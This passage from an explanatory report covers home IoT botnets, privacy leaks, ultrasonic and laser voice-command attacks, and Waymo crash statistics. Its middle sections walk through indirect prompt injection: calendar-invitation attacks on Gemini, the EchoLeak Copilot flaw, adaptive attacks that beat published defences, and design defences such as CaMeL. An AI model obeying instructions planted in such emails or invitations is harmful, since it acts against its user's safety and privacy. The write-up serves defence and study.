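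Estimates of the botnets' size vary widely. Help Net Security puts Aisuru and Kimwolf at one to four million devices. According to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*, Qrator Labs, which sells protection against such attacks, counted 13.5 million in another botnet in early 2026, up from 1.33 million a year before. Counts based on internet addresses can be far too high, because providers often give a home a new address. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai's search traffic from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although no more than about 600,000 devices were active at once.

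On 19 March 2026 US authorities seized internet domains and servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators. The four botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The operators sold other criminals access to the botnets, and some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars. Two of the botnets had reached devices that owners might reasonably have thought were safe behind firewalls.

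The seizures cut the operators off from the devices but did not repair them, and it is hard to tell how much the seizures helped. In its report on January to June, Cloudflare (2026) counted 130 attacks above one terabit a second in the first quarter and 805 in the second. The number dropped to 251 from July to September, and Cloudflare (2026) suggested in its next report that the police action might be the reason. The timing fits poorly, because the number had risen sixfold in the three months right after the seizures. Some of those attacks may not have used household devices. In that half-year, attackers increasingly sent requests in the victim's name to ordinary servers, which then flooded the victim with replies.

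Mirai has stayed in use longer than its creators planned. In August 2026 alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai's, about a fifth of everything it blocked at the network level that quarter. Cloudflare sells protection and benefits when attacks sound alarming, but its network handles enough of the web to make its counts useful. Its systems stop most attacks automatically, which is necessary because 96% of attacks in the third quarter ended within ten minutes, before a person could have responded. So far, such services have done more to protect other people's websites than any improvement in the devices has.

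### Toys, cameras and vacuum cleaners

The more personal danger for owners is that someone breaks into the devices in their home. In early cases collected by Loke, researchers found that an internet-connected Barbie doll could become a listening device, and an 11-year-old took control of a teddy bear over Bluetooth. A study by HP suggested that 70% of connected devices sent their data without encryption. Even with encryption, an observer who can see only when a device sends data, and how much, can sometimes infer what people at home are doing. A burst of data from a sleep monitor, for example, may show that someone has just got out of bed.

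Some robot vacuum cleaners carry a camera and a microphone around the home. In May 2024 intruders took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse at families through the speakers. Ecovacs blamed customers' reused passwords, but two researchers had already warned the company of weaknesses in its products, including a way to bypass the access code that was supposed to protect the camera. The owners found out only because the intruders made noise, so someone who watched silently could have gone undetected.

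Private pictures can also leak without a hacker. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba photographed people at home, including a woman on the toilet. The company sent the pictures to contract workers, who labelled objects in them to train a model to recognise furniture, and some workers posted pictures online. iRobot said that the people in the homes had agreed to the data collection. In this case the need to train AI did contribute to the harm, because a vacuum that navigated by touch would have had no pictures to send.

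### Flaws that AI can find

Mirai's first operators could break into devices with factory passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues expected their successors to exploit flaws in the devices' software, which take more skill to find, and language models have lowered the skill required. In early 2026 a hobbyist who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with the company's servers. He found that the servers also gave him access to about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people, including live pictures and floor plans, because DJI had failed to check who was making the requests. An expert could have found this weakness without AI, but the hobbyist was not an expert and had not been looking for it.

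Defenders can use the same tools. At the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems built partly on language models searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 of these flaws and wrote working repairs for 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about. A maker has some advantages over an attacker, because it has the original code and can search it before the product goes on sale. For a new device with automatic updates, AI could well improve security overall.

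The argument is much weaker for old devices. A product's average number of known, unrepaired flaws equals the rate at which people find flaws times the average time the maker takes to repair one. Suppose AI raises the rate from two a year to 20. If the maker takes a month to repair each flaw, the average rises from about 0.2 to 1.7, and using AI to write the repairs might bring it back down. If the maker has ended support and no longer repairs flaws, the product has 60 known flaws after three years instead of six. An AI system could write all 60 repairs in an afternoon, but they would not help owners unless someone tested them and had a way to deliver them.

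Even so, more flaws do not always mean more danger. Another flaw makes little difference to a camera that still accepts its factory password, because attackers can already get in. New flaws probably add the most danger to devices that were reasonably secure when sold but no longer receive support, such as some routers and televisions from established brands. In November 2016, a single router flaw was enough to take Mirai to its peak, and the number of infected devices fell again because somebody could send out a patch.

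### Language models in the home

A language model in a smart home might turn a request such as "make the house safe at night" into rules for the locks and lights, or describe what a camera has recorded. Apart from hijacked assistants, the new danger is that the model gets the rules or the description wrong.

Wei and colleagues give several reasons to expect mistakes. General language models often do worse than specialised software at recognising objects and working with numbers. They also have trouble with tasks whose steps depend on one another. A model that receives unclear data, such as a blurred picture, cannot collect more by itself. Developers can reduce these problems by connecting the model to specialised detectors, giving it a memory, and letting it request further readings, but this also gives the model more ways to act.

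The measured error rates are hard to apply to products. Wei and colleagues found that researchers with the same aim often test their methods on different tasks and do not compare them. Some researchers use another language model to judge the results, and it may miss the same errors as the first. HomeBench (2025), a published test, gives models commands for a simulated home, including some that no device there can carry out. When such a command involved several devices, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a success rate of 0.0%. Newer models may do far better, but this kind of failure matters in a home because a user who asks to lock a door that has no smart lock needs to know that it was not locked.

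Mistakes about camera pictures can sound just as confident. In late 2025 a journalist testing Google's Gemini for Home received a summary saying that a deer had briefly entered the family room, when the animal was a dog. Even a small error rate is a problem when the event to be detected is rare. If a camera recorded 50 ordinary events a day and a model mistook one in 1,000 of them for a break-in, the family would get a false alarm every 20 days, or about 18 a year. If the home were burgled once in 50 years, there would be about 900 false alarms for each real one, and the family would probably have switched the alarm off long before the burglary.

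A mistaken rule can do more damage than a mistaken description because it stays in force. A model might reasonably decide to unlock the front door whenever the smoke alarm sounds, which would leave the house unlocked every time cooking set off the alarm. Developers can limit this danger by having the model write a rule once and show it to the owner, then having ordinary software run it. The owner can test the rule and rely on it to do the same thing every night, whereas a model that decides afresh each evening might act differently.

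Large models usually run in data centres, so a home that relies on them loses more when its connection or a cloud service fails. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interrupted Alexa and Ring cameras and left some owners of Eight Sleep's connected beds unable to change the temperature. Restoring a service can also cause problems. When Wyze's cameras came back online after an AWS failure in February 2024, about 13,000 customers received pictures from other people's cameras. Engineers had feared common-cause failures like these, but these ones did not depend on AI.

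Ordinary poor security has so far caused much more recorded harm than AI inside the devices. Criminals took over millions of routers, recorders and cameras through shared passwords, missing updates and poorly secured servers, and most of those products did not need AI to work. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because companies measure botnet traffic, while a camera that mistakes a burglar for a neighbour sends no alert and leaves no record of the error.

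## Assistants that obey hidden commands, 2017–2026

Attackers can misuse a digital assistant by giving it a request that it treats as the owner's, without stealing a password or finding a flaw in its maker's servers. They could do this to the first voice assistants by getting a sound into the microphone, and they can do it to assistants built on language models by putting a sentence in an email, a web page or anything else the model reads.

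### Orders from the television

In January 2017 a television presenter in San Diego discussed a six-year-old in Texas who had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa. Viewers complained that the broadcast had set off their own Echos and led to mistaken purchases, according to Fortune (2017). The fact-checking site Snopes could not confirm any of these purchases. Its testers could not get Alexa to order anything until they had answered "yes" to a question about the product. The broadcast may well have activated some speakers, but there is little evidence that it led to many mistaken orders.

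In April 2017, Burger King deliberately triggered Google Home speakers with a television advertisement. It ended by asking Google's assistant about the Whopper, and speakers in viewers' homes read out the Whopper's Wikipedia entry, which Burger King had recently filled with advertising copy. Some people then edited the entry to list rat and toenail clippings among the ingredients. Google quickly blocked the advertisement, but Burger King broadcast slightly different versions the same evening, and these also triggered the speakers (Fortune, 2017). Google had blocked only the original recording, so speakers could still accept commands from a television.

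Amazon also tried to filter out broadcasts. *Why Your Echo Won't Perk Up During Amazon's Super Bowl Ad* (Stone, 2018) describes how the company uses acoustic fingerprints (compact descriptions of a recording) to distinguish its own advertisements from customers' speech. If somebody unexpectedly says "Alexa" on a popular show, Amazon's servers can create a fingerprint on the spot. Amazon said this stops 80% to 90% of devices from responding. At that rate, if the show reached a million Echos, 100,000 to 200,000 would still respond.

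The filter failed in at least one British home, where an Amazon advertisement caused a viewer's Echo to start an order for cat food. The viewer cancelled it and complained to the ASA, the UK's advertising regulator. Amazon told the ASA that it automatically cancels any order the customer does not confirm. The ASA rejected the complaint because no purchase could go through without the account owner's knowledge. The confirmation step protected better than the filter in this case because it did not depend on recognising where the sound came from.

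### Commands that people could not hear

In *DolphinAttack* (2017), Zhang, Yan and colleagues gave voice assistants ultrasonic commands, at frequencies above the 20 kHz limit of human hearing.

A microphone ought to ignore such sounds, but its response is slightly uneven. For an input *s*, the output is roughly *As* + *Bs*², where *A* and *B* are constants. The attacker takes a recorded command *m* and uses it to vary the loudness of an ultrasonic tone of frequency *f*, so that

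*s* = (1 + *m*) cos(2π*ft*)

When the microphone squares this input, the result includes the term *Bm*, the original command at its original, audible pitch. The device's filter then removes the remaining ultrasound, and the speech recogniser receives what appears to be a person talking.

Zhang and colleagues tried inaudible voice commands on 16 types of device and seven speech systems, including Siri and Alexa, and succeeded on nearly all of them. They started a video call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the destination in an Audi's navigation system. The greatest distance at which a command worked ranged from 2 to 175 centimetres, depending mainly on the microphone. An Apple Watch carried out the airplane-mode command every time with simulated office noise, but only 30% of the time with street noise. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), published the same month,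 Song and Mittal reached an Echo more than two metres away and an Android phone more than three metres away.

Distance and walls therefore gave owners some protection. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) got around both with a laser. They had discovered that a microphone responds to changes in the brightness of light as it does to sound, so a laser beam whose brightness follows the recording of a command produces the same kind of signal as a voice. A 5-milliwatt laser, the legal limit for a laser pointer in the United States, controlled a Google Home speaker at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor the team used. The researchers also used a laser from a bell tower to control a speaker 75 metres away, behind a closed double-glazed window.

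An attacker's next step depended on what the device checked before acting on a command. Google Home and Alexa speakers blocked unfamiliar voices from making purchases but let them unlock doors. Phones and tablets checked whether the voice matched the owner's, but only for the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri". For each of the four phones and tablets tested, at least one off-the-shelf synthetic voice was close enough to pass.

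Some locks also required a spoken code. Alexa allowed three wrong guesses before the user had to use a phone app. Google left the check to the lock makers, and the August lock the researchers tested had no limit on guesses. At 13 seconds a guess, a program could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 36 hours. A limit of three guesses, which required no advance in speech recognition or AI, would have cut its chance of success to 0.03%.

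Both teams proposed remedies. Makers could design microphones that suppress ultrasound, as the one in the iPhone 6 Plus already did fairly well, or cover them so that light cannot reach the sensitive part. Neither change would protect existing speakers. Software could also look for signs of an attack by comparing the signals from a speaker's microphones, since a laser normally hits only one while a voice reaches them all, although a wide beam might defeat this check. EarArray, a later defence described in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to detect injected commands, and it classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but that is too few to show much.

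A voice assistant could also ask a random question before taking a sensitive action. An attacker who cannot hear the question could not answer it. Asking for a plain "yes" offers weaker protection, because an attacker who can send a series of commands can also send the "yes".

### How an email becomes an instruction

Hidden voice commands required special equipment near the target or within sight of it. When developers connected language models to email and the web, an attacker could deliver a command from anywhere by writing it down. Consider an assistant whose user asks what the plumber said:

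1. The assistant's software assembles one long text from the developer's rules, a list of available tools and the user's question. Markers show where each part begins.
2. The model processes this text and produces a request to search the user's email.
3. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the plumber's email to the same text.
4. The model processes the whole text again and produces the next step. Normally this is an answer to the user. But if the email contains a sentence worded as an instruction, the model may produce the action that the sentence asks for.
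5. The software carries out that action with the user's permissions.

The weakness is in the fourth step. A conventional program stores its instructions separately from the data it works on. A language model receives both as one sequence of words and symbols, and its response depends on the whole sequence. Training can make it give more weight to the user's words than to an email's, but different wording may overcome this learned tendency.

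*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection and introduced the name. In this attack, someone puts misleading instructions in material the AI system will process, such as a web page, and the system's user is the victim. In direct prompt injection, which was already familiar, users type the instructions themselves, usually to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Greshake and colleagues tested the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on a code-completion tool, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. Text that people could not see on a web page still influenced Bing Chat when it processed the page.

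Greshake and colleagues also described attacks that might become possible as developers gave models more tools. An injected email could make an assistant reveal private data, recommend a fraudulent website or give a false summary of somebody else's message. If the assistant could send email as well as read it, the injection could spread like a computer worm. The attacker would need less technical skill than for most attacks on machine learning, and would not have to script every step, since a capable model can generate the steps towards a stated goal. The researchers concluded that effective defences did not yet exist.

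### A calendar invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested whether such attacks would work on a finished product in a home. They tested the web, phone and Google Assistant versions of Google's Gemini assistant, and attacked only their own accounts. In their scenarios, the attacker knows the victim's email address but has no access to the model. The attacker sends an email, a shared document or, in most of the tests, a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title.

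Google had anticipated part of the danger. Gemini used separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices, and a central model coordinated them. No agent could start another or access another's working text. But the calendar agent had to pass its results, including the invitation's title, to the central model. When the victim asked about upcoming events, the instruction in that title therefore reached the central model, the only part of the system that could operate all the others.

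The instruction told the model to wait until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then use the home controls. In the recorded demonstrations, Gemini opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights after the user thanked it. Other invitations made it delete an event, read abuse aloud, join a video call that showed the user to the attacker, or open a web address containing the titles of the user's meetings.

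The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, but not all of them were demonstrated separately. It describes phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of the attacks that worked, and it cites earlier work for the scenario in which false information is stored in Gemini's long-term memory. An attack's success could depend on the victim's settings, because Google Calendar lets users restrict which invitations appear automatically.

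Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. The impact of an attack is its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, higher for easier attacks. An invitation attack needs only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2) and the victim's email address (2). It takes less than a day to prepare (3), works at any time (3) and relies on something users do often (2). Its average is 2.5, which is above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

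| Attack | Risk when tested | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Filming the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Reading out abuse, starting the boiler, switching lights, finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| False information in long-term memory | Low | Very low |

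Ten of the 14 risks (71%) are high or worse, although the paper gives the figure as 73%. "Very likely" here means that an attack would be easy to carry out and doesn't estimate how many people have suffered one.

The ratings in the last column are sensitive to small changes in scoring. Nassi and colleagues assumed that, with a full set of defences, an attacker would need expert skills, expensive computers, knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. These assumptions lower the average of the six scores to 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". If any one score were a point higher, all six medium risks would become high. The scores are judgements about how hard the attacks would become, and nobody had tested them by attacking the defended system.

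The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025, and the company asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google said it had added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. It thanked the team but called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on Google's own product. Google said it had validated the defences in extensive internal tests, which outsiders could not check without the results.

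Nassi and colleagues hoped their work would change industry opinion, as the 2015 Jeep attack had done for connected cars. Owners of assistants were better off than the Jeep's owners in one respect, because Google could change its service without asking anyone to install a patch.

### EchoLeak

Injected text is also a danger at work, where an assistant can search an employer's files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails, chats and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, which the employee did not have to open. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material, and the instructions could make it put confidential information into a web address that the employee's browser would contact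 automatically.

Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak as a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything in the malicious message. An employee could therefore have lost data even after following all the usual advice about suspicious links. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said that it had not affected any customers.

### Training, filters and repeated attempts

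One defence is to train the model to ignore instructions in material it has only been asked to read. A training method OpenAI described in 2024 ranks instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second and those in web pages or other outside material last. The model trains on examples in which the sources conflict and gets a higher score for following the higher-ranked one. Developers can also add a filter, usually another trained model, that checks incoming text for injections or checks the proposed action before the software executes it.

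Both methods reduce the number of successful attacks, but tests can overstate how well they work. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities examined 12 published defences against injection and similar attacks. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used fixed sets of attacks, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

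Even a low failure rate may not be enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that overall chance to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%. The attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. At the 1% rate, sending one invitation to each of 100,000 users would produce about 1,000 successes, and the extra invitations cost almost nothing to send.

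Some tasks and wordings are much more vulnerable than others, so real attempts are not independent. In November 2025, Anthropic published figures for its Claude Opus 4.5 model from tests with the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and when the attacker had 100 attempts, at least one succeeded in 63% of cases. The formula would have predicted 99%, which overstates the danger in this test, but reporting only the single-attempt figure would have understated it far more.

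A speech recogniser that mishears one command in 100 will occasionally annoy its owner. But an attacker looks for the wording that causes the failure and uses it repeatedly, so the recogniser's average error rate in ordinary use is a poor measure of security.

### Asking the user

A confirmation request protects a user even when the model has followed an injected instruction, provided that ordinary software enforces the request so the model cannot skip it. The request should describe the action, such as "Open the bedroom window?", and not repeat the model's reason for it. The user's reply should count only as an answer to that question. In the attacks on Gemini, a "thanks" from the user was enough to trigger an action the user had never been told about.

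People will stop reading confirmation requests if they see too many. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an attack. The user will approve harmless requests for most of a year before the first harmful one appears, and will probably approve that one too. Drivers who supervise automation become complacent in the same way. Confirmation works best for a few serious actions, such as unlocking a door or sending money.

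Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, and a button that reverses an action afterwards. The second button could close a window that the assistant had opened, which is useful if the owner is at home, but it could not recover an email that had already reached a stranger.

### Limiting what an injection can reach

Developers can also assume that some injections will succeed and design assistants to limit the damage. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, all at once. Copilot had all three when Aim Security examined it. Removing any one of them blocks the theft. An assistant that reads the user's mail but cannot contact outside addresses cannot send stolen data to an attacker, and one that browses the web without access to the user's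 files has no private data to leak.

An attacker, however, can make an assistant open a window without using private data or getting a message back. In October 2025 Meta proposed a broader version, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. A home assistant that reads invitations from strangers and controls the windows has all three, so a person should approve its actions.

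The rule is easy to check, but it excludes much of what people want from an assistant. Arranging a plumber's visit, for example, involves reading a stranger's email, consulting a private calendar and sending a reply. Developers can divide such a task into stages with different permissions. The assistant might lose access to the locks once it reads an email from outside, and regain it only when the user starts a new request.

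Nassi and colleagues propose a similar restriction, along with a test that compares two runs of the same request, one with the outside material and one without it. If the planned actions differ, the assistant asks the user before it proceeds. The test would have caught the window attack, because answering a question about the week's events does not require opening a window. But it would also interrupt legitimate tasks whose next step depends on the material, such as booking whatever time the plumber proposes.

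### Planning before reading

The most ambitious defence is to decide the assistant's actions before any untrusted text reaches the model that plans them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, mostly at Google and ETH Zurich, developed one such system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

If the user says, "Send my partner the time the plumber suggested," a planning model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the plumber's latest email, extract the time and send it to the partner. A second model reads the email and fills in the time, but it has no tools and cannot add steps to the program. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it applies fixed rules, such as a ban on sending private data to an address found in an outsider's email.

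A malicious email can still give a false time, and the partner will receive it. But it cannot make the assistant unlock the door, because the program contains no such step. This guarantee holds even if neither model recognises the attack, provided the software and the rules are correct. Somebody also has to write rules that suit the user.

The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. It completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, a loss of about one in 12 of the tasks an assistant could otherwise do. CaMeL also had to process nearly three times as much text, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

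Some tasks do not fit the design. If the user says, "Do whatever my landlord's email asks," the planner cannot write the program without knowing what the email contains. The user has deliberately let the email determine what the assistant does, and software cannot easily tell the landlord's genuine requests from any an intruder has added.

### Solving the problem or containing it

Security agencies doubt that developers can eliminate prompt injection. In 2023 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security described the indirect form as a weakness intrinsic to the technology. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes a command to a database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately. The UK agency pointed out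 that a language model has no such separation, and warned that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully. It advised them to reduce the risk and limit the consequences of a successful attack.

Developers have said much the same about their own products. OpenAI, whose web browser has a built-in agent, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time in its tests, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. These statements are somewhat credible because both companies would have preferred to announce a solution. But the companies also benefit from lowering expectations, since customers may be less inclined to blame them for a problem widely described as unsolvable.

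CaMeL is a more hopeful response to a narrower problem. It is meant to guarantee that certain actions cannot result even if the model is deceived. This is compatible with the agencies' warning, which concerns the model itself. The disagreement is over how much usefulness people will give up for such a guarantee. For a home assistant with a fixed list of devices, the loss may be small, since few people need their assistant to operate windows in response to a stranger's invitation. For an assistant that handles any task on any website, nobody has shown how to provide the guarantee without restricting the range of tasks, so containment is the more realistic aim.

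### Assistants on sale in 2026

The percentages above come from tests of models, experimental agents and browser software. They do not apply directly to Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri, which each have their own filters, permissions and confirmation requests.

Nassi and colleagues tested complete products, but they tested Gemini in early 2025, before Google added its defences. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported another attack on Gemini that began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini copied details of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read in some workplace set-ups. Google fixed this flaw too. Attacks through the calendar were therefore still possible after Google added its earlier defences, although one successful method is not enough to estimate how often they succeed.

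To compare the three assistants, testers would need to give each one the same harmful goals and the same number of attempts, and adapt their attacks to each product's defences. They would need to count actions carried out without the user's informed approval, because opening a window does more harm than including a suspicious sentence in a reply. They would also need to report how many ordinary requests each assistant refused, because an assistant that refused every request would also resist every attack. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, even 100 independent attempts without a successful attack would show only that the version tested had a failure rate below about 3%.

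## The crash record of driverless taxis, 2020–2026

The safety of driverless taxis is easier to judge than that of digital assistants, because US regulators require taxi operators to report crashes, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Nobody outside the companies that make digital assistants knows how often the assistants carry out a stranger's instructions in ordinary use.

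Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove 74,000 rider-only miles there that year and 20.9 million in 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Waymo reports that the total for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% improvement in injuries would take about 161 million miles, so the fleet has driven far enough to judge injuries but not nearly far enough to judge deaths.

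### How the comparison works

Simply comparing the number of crashes in company reports with the number in police records would make driverless taxis look much worse than they are, because the two sources cover different crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators to report almost any contact, while a human driver who scrapes a bumper may not report it to anyone. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

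Waymo focuses on crashes that injure somebody, inflate an airbag, or cause a serious injury or death. These crashes are rarer than minor ones, so measuring how often they happen takes more miles of driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board. That was enough to detect moderate or large differences only in minor collisions.

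NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so there are probably 100 for every 68 on record. Waymo therefore raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers by 47%. The estimate is national and could be wrong for a particular city, but without the adjustment Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

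Comparing a driverless taxi's crash rate with the number of human crashes per mile can also make the taxi look worse than it is. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but its crash rate is twice the human figure of one per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this mistake by counting crashed vehicles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

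A fair comparison also requires human crash rates from similar streets. Waymo takes human crashes and mileage from state records for the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods its taxis serve. For example, if human drivers crash four times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown, they average 2.6 crashes per million miles. If the taxis do 80% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.6, the rate human drivers would average on the same mix of streets. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the method cannot adjust for time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

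The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so it includes a Waymo hit by another driver while waiting at a red light. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one crash excluded for this reason. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. An SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

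### Waymo's results to June 2026

Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles on comparable streets, so they would have had about 57 over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had about three, or 95% fewer. Three is a small number, and chance could produce it if the true average for that distance were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated and 82% fewer injury crashes, about 182 compared with 1,023. The reduction in injury crashes varies a good deal by type:

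| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
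| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. A car has more control over whether it hits the vehicle ahead than over whether it is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Understanding AI read Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, half of those at a stop sign or traffic light.

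A car that brakes for no good reason could cause the vehicle behind to hit it. Another driver hit one Waymo after it stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. But other vehicles hit Waymos from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, so crashes caused by needless braking are probably uncommon.

When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, the usual mistake was to stop in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but rolled onto his foot. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. The software should have moved the car a few inches, although the Cruise crash in San Francisco had made it seem obvious that a car should stay still after hitting someone.

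The percentages also depend heavily on how often human drivers crash in each city. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction was 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, where the human rate was 2.49. The overall reduction of 82% is a poor forecast for a new city where human drivers crash less often.

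Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software, although strictly the evidence for one version does not carry over to the next. The results have been steady, however. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* put the reduction in airbag crashes at 83% at the end of 2024, using figures for Phoenix and San Francisco. In March 2026, Waymo (2026) again reported 83%, based on more than 170 million miles, and the figure was 82% in June, roughly 100 million miles later. If an update had made the cars much more dangerous for long, the average would probably have changed.

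### Deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but does not publish a separate rate for them, because it has driven too few miles. At the rate typical of recent American driving, roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over 271 million miles.

At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. One died in San Francisco in January 2025 in a collision involving a stationary Waymo, according to the company's report to the regulator, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The second was a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe in September 2025 while it was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away, according to Waymo's account in Boing Boing (2025). Neither account suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but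 both came from the company.

If these were the only two deaths by June 2026, the count is no evidence of an improvement over the average American driver. A fleet exactly as dangerous as that driver would have two deaths or fewer over this distance about 36% of the time. The national rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads.

Waymo's other evidence about deaths comes from simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are promising, but they cover only crashes that people caused, and a driverless car may have fatal crashes of a kind that no human driver would.

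A single crash can still noticeably change the serious-injury figures. Wong (2026) reported in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a November 2026 crash involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries and hurt two others. Police were still investigating. If both cars were in the collision, Waymo's method would count it twice in the serious-injury category, which had about three entries in June.

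### Two checks involving insurers

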